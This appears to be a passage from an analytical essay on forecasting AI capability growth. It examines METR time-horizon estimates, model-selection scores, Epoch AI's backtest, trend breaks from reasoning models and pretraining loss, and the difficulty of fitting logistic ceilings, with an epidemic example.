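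Some gaps in the series come from METR's workload, because METR skips certain releases and measures others long after they come out. Other gaps come from the analyst's choice of which models to include. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) bases its projection to 2030 on an exponential fitted only to the 10 of METR's 32 models whose names contain "gpt". That rule includes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, but excludes OpenAI's own o1 and o3 and every model from Anthropic and Google.

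The newest models matter most for judging whether a trend is bending, and their horizons depend most on how METR analyses the results. In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry tried several reasonable changes to the analysis of Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon METR had measured.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
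| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Other formulas for how success falls with task length | up to 35% lower |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the human completion times | 7 hours 38 minutes |

A perfect record on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there force the fitted curve to be shallower. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve, and the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also raised horizons by mistakenly penalising steep curves. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

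The adjustment for human completion times is the least certain. Barry estimates that about 80% of human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's "true" length. Where METR had no successful attempt, it relied on an expert's guess, which is usually within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be too high. To estimate the correction, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. He stresses that the correct reduction for Opus 4.6 could be anything from nothing to 60%.

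Many of these changes barely affect the 50% horizons of older models, so they would lower the end of the series and weaken the case for an upward bend. The drop from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes equals about 97 days of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. However, most results stayed within METR's published intervals, and Barry thinks the selection of tasks creates more uncertainty than the formulas do. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 complained that only 14 of METR's original tasks took humans between one and four hours, the range in which the frontier moved during 2025. Success on one or two more of them could noticeably shift a model's horizon.

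### Fit scores that penalise complexity

A curve with more parameters can always follow the data at least as closely as a simpler curve that it contains as a special case. Statisticians correct for this with a penalty. Two common scores are the Akaike information criterion and the Bayesian information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2·ln L

BIC = k·ln n − 2·ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted curve makes the data. Lower scores are better. With 15 frontier models, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 2 under AIC and ln 15, or about 2.7, under BIC. In a least-squares fit, a curve with one more parameter has to reduce the sum of squared errors by about 12.5% to match the simpler curve's AIC and by about 16.5% to match its BIC.

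Leave-one-out scores serve the same purpose without counting parameters. The analyst removes one observation, fits the curve to the rest, and records the logarithm of the probability that this fit assigns to the missing observation. The analyst repeats this for every observation and adds up the results to get the score, where higher is better. A curve that is too flexible fits noise, so it predicts the missing observations badly.

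These scores can show that an extra bend is justified within the period the data cover, but not what happens afterwards. A logistic curve with a distant ceiling and an exponential have nearly the same likelihood, so BIC favours the exponential because it has one parameter fewer. It would do so whether growth reached a ceiling in two years or never reached one.

The comparison also depends on which data the analyst holds out for testing. Barry removed one family of similar tasks at a time and tested how well a dozen or so formulas predicted each AI's success on the removed tasks. The best was a version of METR's formula that gives every AI the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian ran a similar test, removing a fifth of the task families at a time, and their curve with a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes did even better. Both tests measure how well a formula predicts an existing AI's success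 on unfamiliar tasks. Neither uses release dates, so a better score is not evidence about how horizons grow. Removing one AI from the middle of a series and predicting it from its neighbours is closer to the forecaster's problem, but it tests interpolation, while forecasting requires extrapolation.

### Four growth curves that fit METR's data equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post updated after publication, applied a leave-one-out score to the growth curves themselves. METR works in two stages: it first estimates each AI's horizon and then fits a trend to the horizons. Moss fitted everything at once, from the individual task results up to the trend. The core is an item response model:

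p(AI i succeeds at task j) = σ(aⱼ · (θᵢ − bⱼ))

θᵢ is the AI's ability, bⱼ is the task's difficulty, and aⱼ measures how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human completion time, plus a random term, because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are. The random term turned out to be large. A sizeable share of tasks were as hard for the AIs as an average task 22 times longer. Ability equals a growth curve f(release date) plus another random term, since AIs released on the same day aren't equally capable.

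Moss tried four versions of f: a straight line with two parameters, a quadratic with three, a power law with three, and an S-curve with four. Because difficulty is linear in log time, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in hours, with a fitted doubling time of about 4.3 months. The quadratic gives superexponential growth. The power law can give subexponential or superexponential growth, and its fit to these data was superexponential.

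The four versions had leave-one-out scores within about six points of each other and predicted the probability of success almost equally accurately, but they forecast very different dates for the 50% horizon. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of the intervals discussed earlier.

| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
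| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The AI Futures Project has associated the 125-year threshold with an AI that automates coding. It is 1,500 times one month, or about 10.6 doublings further on, which takes the straight line just under four years at 4.3 months per doubling. The three rising curves reach the one-month threshold within ten months of each other. At 125 years, the straight line and the quadratic are 31 months apart, and neither curve's interval includes the other's central date. Moss's summary was "Your priors rule here," and a reader who saw only one of the two rows would not know that the other curve was just as compatible with the data.

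The clearest example is a fifth version, in which Moss fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date and estimated that date. A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, a spread of probabilities over possible dates, and shifts it towards the dates that best explain the data. Here the final estimate hardly differed from the prior, so a "singularity date" taken from this fit would mainly reflect the analyst's starting assumption.

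The scores were probably so close because of how they are calculated. A leave-one-out score in this kind of model usually removes one AI's result on one task. The AI's hundred or more other results determine its estimated ability far better than the trend does, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction or the score. If Moss's score works this way, the near-tie is weak evidence that the four curves describe progress over time equally well.

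Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper, replied in the comments that the analysis used only METR's revised data set, while earlier measurements went back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected the straight line and a slightly superexponential power law to fit the whole period best, and the other shapes to fit poorly. Moss refitted all four to the combined data. A kink appeared among the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no single smooth curve followed it well, yet the scores were now within about three points of each other. This supports the suspicion that the score is not very sensitive to the shape of the trend. Korenblit, a student who followed up in the comments, fitted a trend with one break, which fell in early 2024 and raised the slope from 0.41 to 3.14. The broken line fitted only slightly better than the straight one, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

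Moss and Kwa also disagreed about 80% horizons, the task length at which an AI succeeds four times in five. Moss had argued that METR's figures were about ten times too long because they described a task of average difficulty for its length. For a randomly chosen task, he argued, the horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to the results of all the tasks at each length, so the hard ones already count, and Moss withdrew that description of METR's method. Their estimates still differed widely. For the newest model in the analysis, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's estimates were 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a randomly chosen one.

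Barry's own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons came out short because Moss treated guessed task lengths like measured ones. Where METR had both, he recalled, only about 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measured times. In a growth forecast, this disagreement affects the level. Under the straight line, switching from an average task to a random one delays the one-month and 125-year horizons by the same 20 months. But the choice of curve matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

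### Epoch AI's backtest of eight curves

A backtest shows what each curve would have forecast at an earlier date. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI ran one on four measures of capability: the ECI, the natural logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. It built the last two with item response models much like the one above.

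It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score (for METR, the log of the horizon) and t is time in years.

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | y = a + b·t |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a break; BIC decides |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t·(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² |
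| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·exp(c·t) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the study did not test logistic curves. On METR's data, the curve called "exponential" is a double exponential in hours.

Epoch AI refitted every curve each time it moved the cutoff forward by one observation, a procedure called expanding-window cross-validation. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the maths index and January 2025 for WeirdML. It computed errors for the next model and for all models released within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months of the cutoff, and chose the six-month window in advance as the main test. It also calculated some errors day by day, so that months with many releases didn't dominate.

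Epoch AI then checked whether the rankings were stable by dropping single models, or a single block covering a tenth of the days, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined a "best-performing" set. Epoch AI calls this an approximate check and not a formal test, which seems right, because dropping one model from a short series barely changes it.

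On the ECI, METR's horizons and the maths index, a single straight line from 2023 onwards did badly. The best performer across the three was the reasoning split, which gives reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before answering) their own trend. These models started from a higher level than the others and then improved about two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure. The study is therefore good evidence that progress accelerated, but it doesn't settle whether the pace changed once or will keep increasing.

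Unlike the other three measures, WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, which labs can train on more easily because a computer can check the answers. However, the WeirdML series includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change in trend. Until there are more long-running measures from other fields, a forecaster has little basis for assuming that progress is also accelerating on work that a computer can't grade.

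The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. An analyst in June 2024 had no public reasoning models to fit a second line to and no particular reason to draw one. Epoch AI built its curve around these models in 2026, knowing that they had mattered. The early windows also have as few as four or five data points, for curves with up to four parameters.

Epoch AI and Moss both used METR's revised data, but a straight line lost in Epoch AI's backtest and tied in Moss's analysis because the two tests fit it differently. In the backtest, the line is fitted only to early data, so it is too shallow for the models that follow and its errors accumulate. Moss's fit includes the later models, which makes the line steeper, and a random term for each AI absorbs the remaining error. Moss also notes that the revised data begin roughly where the trend bends, so they include little of the slower phase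 that a straight line would miss. The backtest is more relevant to choosing a curve for forecasting.

Its main weakness is that it has few separate tests, because forecasts from neighbouring cutoffs share most of their training data and outcomes. The table counts the non-overlapping six-month periods that fit between the first cutoff and the study's publication in April 2026.

| Measure | First cutoff | Separate six-month tests, at most |
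|---|---|---|
| METR 50% horizon | January 2024 | 4 |
| ECI | June 2024 | 3 |
| Maths index | September 2024 | 3 |
| WeirdML V2 | January 2025 | 2 |

That makes at most 12, and they aren't independent, because they cover the same calendar months and many of the same AIs. On three of the four measures, the result depends largely on one event, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, so a curve that happened to allow for a speed-up around then did well on all three. More benchmarks over the same two years would measure that event more precisely but would not add a second one.

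The tests are short, too. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, six months covers about 1.4 doublings, while growing from 12 hours to one month takes 3.8 doublings. Epoch AI also calculated errors at 12 months, or about 2.8 doublings, but each series is long enough for only one or two separate tests of that length.

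## Exponential trends and trends with a break

An exponential trend has only two parameters, a starting level and a doubling time, so a forecaster can estimate it from a dozen data points. It also has a longer track record on AI than any rival curve. METR's series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, and METR found that for models released up to March 2025, an exponential matched the horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. METR later found similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, although the levels differ widely. For example, horizons for visual computer work are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

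Over such a long series, an error in one model's horizon hardly affects the slope. A researcher who co-wrote the time-horizon paper argues in a note for METR that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A rough calculation supports this. Claude Opus 4.5, released 81 months after GPT-2, has a horizon of 320 minutes on METR's revised tasks. That is 15.2 doublings from half a second and 12.6 from three seconds, so a sixfold change in GPT-2's horizon changes the average doubling time only from 5.3 to 6.4 months.

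Exponential growth in time horizons also has a plausible mechanism. If an AI independently fails each step of a task with probability q, it completes n steps with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Its horizon, the task length at which this probability is one half, is about 0.69/q steps. An AI that fails 2% of steps has a horizon of about 34 steps, and one that fails 1% has a horizon of about 69, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. In machine learning, errors often fall as a power of the data or computing power used, and developers have increased both roughly exponentially. If the error rate is inversely proportional to an input that grows fourfold a year, the horizon also grows about fourfold a year, doubling every six months.

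METR's data only partly fit this account. A 30-minute task should contain many more steps than a 2-minute one, yet Nguyen and Fithian found the two about equally hard for AIs. Random slips would also make an AI succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The error rate q is probably closer to the share of steps that an AI cannot do at all.

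If this mechanism is roughly right, the exponential lasts only as long as the inputs keep growing at the same rate. If input growth slowed from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time would lengthen from six months to about 20, and nobody could have predicted the change from past horizons alone. An exponential fit is also misleading when the growth rate has already changed within the data, because it averages the old and new rates.

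### The fitting window

Suppose horizons doubled every 7 months until the end of 2023 and every 3.5 months from then until the end of 2025, with evenly spaced models and no measurement error. An exponential fitted to the data from 2019 onwards gives a doubling time of 5.8 months. Starting the fit in 2023 gives 4.0 months, and only a fit that starts in 2024 or later gives the current 3.5 months.

METR's real estimates have the same pattern. The table lists them with the models and tasks behind each.

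| Published | Models in the fit | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 12 frontier models, 2019 to early 2025 | about 170 | 207 days |
| January 2026, original tasks | since 2019 / 2023 / 2024 | 170 | 196 / 165 / 109 days |
| January 2026, revised tasks | since 2019 / 2023 / 2024 | 228 | 196 / 131 / 89 days |
| November 2026 | public models | largely software tasks | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

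In the revised row, the fit since 2019 still uses the original measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not re-test them.

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time even over the same window, from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023. METR explains that the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two fits measure slightly different trends.

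The most recent horizons also depend on tasks whose length nobody has measured well. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the estimates it used for the rest are probably too high, which would exaggerate the acceleration. As a rough check, METR (2026) capped every task at eight hours. Recent 50% horizons fell by 10–15%, and older ones changed less. That drop equals about a month of progress, far too little to explain why the doubling time fell from 196 days to 89. ErnestScribbler points out that the doubling time itself could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which outsiders cannot test.

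METR's headline doubling times of 7 months, then about 4, then 3.6 cannot show whether progress sped up during 2026, because they come from different time windows and task sets. In January 2026 METR already had an estimate of 2.9 months for models since 2024, which is shorter than November's 3.6 months. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, handled time windows more carefully. In August 2025 he put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before.

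A short window follows the current pace more closely but contains fewer models, so its estimate is noisier. METR's January estimates can be checked against a later measurement. They gave doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, the last from the shortest window. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, these imply horizons of about 18, 34 and 83 hours a year later. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues measured public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, which is between the forecasts from the two longer windows and about a third of the forecast from the shortest. The comparison is loose because the same model may have a different horizon on the new tasks, but it does not support the idea that the latest window is always best.

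### Fitting a break

Instead of discarding the older data, an analyst can keep all of it and let the trend change at a date T:

log h(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T) + d·[t ≥ T]

The slope before the break is b, and c is the change in slope. The term max(0, t − T) is 0 before T and then equals the time since T. The final bracket is 0 before T and 1 from T on, so d is the jump in level at T. Setting d to 0 gives two lines that meet at T.

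For any fixed T, this is ordinary least squares. The analyst tries every plausible date and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. There must be a minimum number of models on each side of T, because with only one model after the break, the second line can pass exactly through it, even if that measurement was lucky.

Two lines that meet at a break use two more parameters than one line, c and T. With 15 models, they have a better BIC than one line only if they reduce the sum of squared errors by at least 30%. If the trend can also jump at the break, the reduction has to be at least 42%.

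Even this penalty is probably too lenient, because the analyst chose the break date T by picking the date that made the break look largest. When the trend is steady, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time if the date is fixed in advance. With ten candidate dates and independent tests, at least one would give a false positive about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is between 5% and 40%. An analyst can calculate it by simulating a few thousand steady trends with realistic measurement errors, running the same search on each, and counting how often the best break improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real data. Using a date from outside the series, such as the release of a new kind of model, avoids the search, but it helps less if the analyst looked for an event because the curve already seemed to bend.

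### A jump in level or a change in slope

A jump and a change in slope can look alike for a year but lead to very different forecasts. In the next table, horizons double every 7 months before the break. In one column they then jump about 3.3-fold and resume doubling every 7 months, and in the other they start doubling every 3.5 months. The entries are multiples of the horizon just before the break.

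| Months after the break | Jump, then the old pace | No jump, faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 35 | 116 |
| 36 | 116 | 1,248 |

A measurement at month 12 can't separate the two curves, and at month 6 they differ by less than a factor of two, about the size of METR's usual error for one model. Separating them requires measuring models from several dates after the break.

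This ambiguity matters in a dispute about Anthropic. METR investigated the company and reported in November 2026 that its AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the published measure was AECI, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that the public report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the AECI chart without Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. He expected a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a moderate speed-up, and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. He accepts METR's argument that a jump alone does not fit. The difference between 1.63 and 2 matters little over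 one more year, but it compounds in longer forecasts.

### Reasoning models

The best-understood break in AI capability came in 2024. That September, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which it had trained using reinforcement learning on a much larger scale than before. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers. The timing is consistent with Epoch AI's backtest, in which forecasts were most accurate when reasoning models and other models had separate trends.

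The match in timing is imperfect, because the single best break that Korenblit found in METR's data fell in early 2024, months before the first reasoning model. With so few models around that date, the estimate could easily be off by half a year. Developers may also have begun using more reinforcement learning on coding before they released anything called a reasoning model.

Industry-wide trends can also hide when each company changed pace. In a late-2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous nostalgebraist splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by company. The slope of the frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, but only OpenAI had sped up. Anthropic's slope did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. If the whole industry had sped up twice, it would now be improving four times as fast as it was at first, but it isn't. Nostalgebraist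 attributes the pattern to Anthropic getting the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later.

According to Cotra, METR thinks AI systems doing Anthropic's research are probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. The two accounts agree about the past but lead to different forecasts. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow faster than total spending only while its share is small, so its boost should fade, whereas AI that speeds up research might cause further acceleration. Nostalgebraist's comparison shows that automation isn't needed to explain a twofold speed-up, but automation may still have played a part. Since METR's reasons are confidential, outsiders can't settle the matter.

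If forecasters know what caused a break, they can at least say what would end the new trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's 3.6-month doubling time in November also amounts to tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by then.

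### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second possible break appeared in a different kind of measurement, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and researchers often express it as perplexity. Labs rarely disclose this loss, but Pachocki published OpenAI's record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026).

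*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same set of OpenAI's own code. It fits log perplexity with two lines that meet in February 2026. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell further in the following nine months (about 0.12) than in the previous three years (about 0.07). The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model.

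The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this was mostly a one-time catch-up. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which is consistent with a stall. If gw is right, the sensible rate to extend is the average over the whole record, about 0.05 a year. This is roughly twice the early rate and less than a third of the recent one.

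Part of the break might also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into units for the model to predict, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published figures are losses per unit and don't correct for the change, larger units would make the later models look worse than they are, which would hide some early progress and exaggerate the break. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

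The loss broke trend, but the broader capability measures, the ECI and METR's own index (the MCI), did not break in the same way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, which could explain the gap. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

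Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage behind the 2024 break, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Nobody has a reliable way to convert loss into hours of work, so a forecaster can't turn a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss curve into a new doubling time for the time horizon. The acceleration is better treated as a sign that one of the inputs has changed, which makes a break in the horizon trend more likely.

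### Breaks that have not happened yet

A piecewise curve describes past breaks but gives no information about the next one. Extending its last segment assumes that no further break will occur, as extending a plain exponential does, and uses a slope estimated from fewer data points. The resulting interval is again too narrow, because every simulated future keeps the current pace.

A forecaster can instead model future breaks as random events that occur at some average rate and each change the pace by a random amount. Suppose the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months and each break is equally likely to double or halve that pace. Three years without a break would bring 10 doublings (1,024-fold growth). A single break halfway through would bring 5 + 10 = 15 doublings if the pace doubled and 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 if it halved.

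METR's series has had one widely accepted break in nearly eight years, which suggests a rate of about one every eight years. If the 2026 change in pretraining loss counts as a second break, the rate would be about one every four years. The table gives the result of averaging over all possible break dates and numbers of breaks.

| Average rate of breaks | Chance of no break in three years | Doublings in three years, 80% interval | Growth, 80% interval |
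|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 10 | 1,024-fold |
| One every eight years | 69% | 8.2 to 13.7 | about 300-fold to 13,000-fold |
| One every four years | 47% | 6.7 to 16.8 | about 100-fold to 110,000-fold |

The median stays at 10 doublings in every row. The intervals extend further above the median than below it because a pace twice as fast adds more doublings than a pace half as fast removes. The table leaves out uncertainty about the current doubling time, which would widen the intervals further.

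The rate of breaks is a guess, since a single break in 7.75 years is statistically compatible with anything from one every 300 years to one every 17 months. The sizes of future breaks are even less certain, because the few known examples were all speed-ups and a shortage of chips or money could easily cause a slowdown. A forecaster should publish the assumed rate and sizes and show how the forecast interval changes when they do.

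The calculation also assumes that breaks are independent. That would be wrong if each speed-up in AI research made the next one come sooner, as Cotra thinks may now be happening. A continuously accelerating curve would then describe the trend better than a series of separate breaks.

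## Logistic curves and the problem of the ceiling

So far, the breaks that forecasters have found in AI trends have been speed-ups, but most growth eventually slows because something it depends on runs out. For example, suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on AI and triples that amount every year. After nine years, its spending would exceed the output of the whole world economy, roughly $110 trillion. The tripling must therefore end before then, but the calculation doesn't show whether it will end next year or in year eight.

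Forecasters often expect a slowdown too soon when they know one must come. Examples in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* include United Nations projections that birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling, and World Energy Outlook forecasts, repeated year after year, that growth in solar power would flatten when it didn't. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) add the example of oil in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. Since the 1950s, analysts have fitted bell-shaped curves to world production and announced an imminent peak, while production has kept rising. These examples were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

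The airspeed record leveled off at about 3,500 km/h, but only after three or four generations of engines. Each generation improved, reached its limit and gave way to the next. A forecaster who correctly worked out the limit of propellers, and used it as the ceiling for all aircraft, would have forecast too low a record.

Chips and money are limited, but a ceiling on the time horizon is an extra assumption, because an AI that could do every task would have an infinite time horizon.

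### Why early data leave the ceiling free

The logistic law has an exact solution that shows how the ceiling K enters. If E(t) is the exponential that the curve follows while it is still small, then

1/x(t) = 1/K + 1/E(t)

Rearranging gives x = E · (1 − x/K), so the percentage by which a logistic falls below its exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling and 10% at 10%. At the inflection point, which is half the ceiling, the gap is 50%, about the size of METR's usual error for a single model.

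On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls by the share of the ceiling already reached. A time horizon that started out doubling every 131 days would double every 146 days at 10% of its ceiling, well inside METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate. The doubling time leaves that interval only at about 19% of the ceiling, nine months before the inflection.

A logistic has three parameters, so three exact readings determine it. Suppose a quantity reads 25, then 50 one doubling time later, and should read 100 after another doubling time. The table shows how the logistic through all three points changes when the last reading is slightly wrong.

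| Third reading | Fitted ceiling | Fitted inflection |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (20% too low) | 125 | 0.6 doubling times ago |
| 90 (10% too low) | 250 | 0.7 doubling times ahead |
| 95 (5% too low) | 500 | 1.9 doubling times ahead |
| 99 (1% too low) | 2,500 | 4.5 doubling times ahead |
| 100 (exact) | none | never |
| 105 (5% too high) | none | none: the curve reaches infinity after 2.7 doubling times |

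The fitted ceiling here is 25 divided by the fractional error, so halving the error doubles the ceiling. METR's errors on single models are much larger than any in the table. A longer series averages some of them out, but the estimate of the ceiling still depends on a slight bend among the newest points. METR doesn't fit a logistic to its horizons, partly because small differences in data from only the left side of the curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings), and partly because it has seen no sign of slowing.

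Sandberg and colleagues show that perfect data might not help either. They write the growth law as

dy/dt = k · H(y) · y

where k is the early growth rate and H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling L. In a logistic, H falls in a straight line from the start. But suppose H stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling and only then begins to fall. Growth is then purely exponential up to that point, whatever the ceiling is. Infinitely many readings without any error would not separate a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5 as long as every reading was below one half. Statisticians call such a parameter unidentifiable.

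A logistic fit avoids this difficulty only by assuming the straight-line damping. If nothing else supports that assumption, the resulting ceiling has what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty". They illustrate this by simulating two epidemics. In each, a tenth of the population differs from the rest in immunity and in how fast it becomes infectious, but the differences are not the same in both. Cumulative cases match for 18 days and then diverge sharply, because the early cases contain almost no information about the other nine tenths.

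### How the fitted inflection moves with the forecast date

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated a single outbreak person by person and repeatedly fitted a logistic to the cumulative cases as the outbreak progressed. The true inflection came around day 20. Until then, each new fit placed the inflection close to the day of the forecast, as if it were about to happen. The estimated final number of cases was just as unstable, and both estimates settled only after the true inflection.

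The table of three readings suggests why. A last point that is 5% to 20% too low is enough to put the inflection within two doubling times of the present. When the last point is too high, the fit has no ceiling, and an analyst who wants an S-curve is likely to reject or constrain it. The remaining fits therefore mostly predict an early inflection.

Sandberg and colleagues cite a study that calculated how much each parameter of a growth model affects the data. Early readings depend strongly on the growth rate and hardly at all on the ceiling, and after the inflection this reverses. A ceiling fitted before the inflection tends to be about twice the current level, and Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating it as a lower bound on the real one. This advice assumes that damping grows at least as fast as in a logistic. If damping is strong early and increases little after that, the fitted ceiling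 is more likely to be an upper bound.

### Four curves for the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak

Two other S-curves relax the symmetry of the logistic. The Gompertz law is dx/dt = r·x·ln(K/x). Its growth rate falls from the very beginning, and it reaches its inflection at about 37% of the ceiling, not 50%, so the slow approach to the ceiling takes up more of the curve. The Richards law adds a shape parameter s:

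dx/dt = (r/s) · x · (1 − (x/K)^s)

At s = 1 the curve is the logistic, and as s approaches 0 it becomes the Gompertz. Changing s moves the inflection point up or down.

Epidemiologists used all of these in 2026 on an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire ebolavirus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026) fitted four curves by least squares to 21 cumulative totals from official reports. Confirmed cases rose from 8 on 14 May to 2,073 on 14 July, while the doubling time lengthened from under two days to about four weeks.

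| Curve | Typical error (cases) | BIC (lower is better) | Final number of cases, K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 128 | 272.5 | no limit |
| Logistic | 56 | 240.8 | 2,435 |
| Gompertz | 34.1 | 220.1 | 3,512 |
| Richards, s at least 0.01 | 34.4 | 223.4 | 3,486 |
| Richards, s unrestricted | 18.9 | about 198 | more than 24,000 |

The Gompertz scored best of the four, and the Richards curve only approximated it, with s at the lowest value allowed. Mwenebitu and colleagues had set that limit to exclude biologically implausible curves. When they removed it, s fell to about −0.66, the typical error nearly halved, and the ceiling rose sevenfold. They did not publish a BIC for that fit, but the formula they used for the other curves gives about 198, far better than the Gompertz. They concluded that nobody could identify the final size of the outbreak from these data.

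The fits also differed on whether the outbreak had already passed its inflection. The logistic and Gompertz fits put the inflection in late June. An unrestricted Richards curve with s = −0.66 has its inflection at about a fifth of its ceiling, or roughly 4,700 cases, more than twice the total reported at the time. On that curve the epidemic was still speeding up, although its doubling time had been lengthening for two months.

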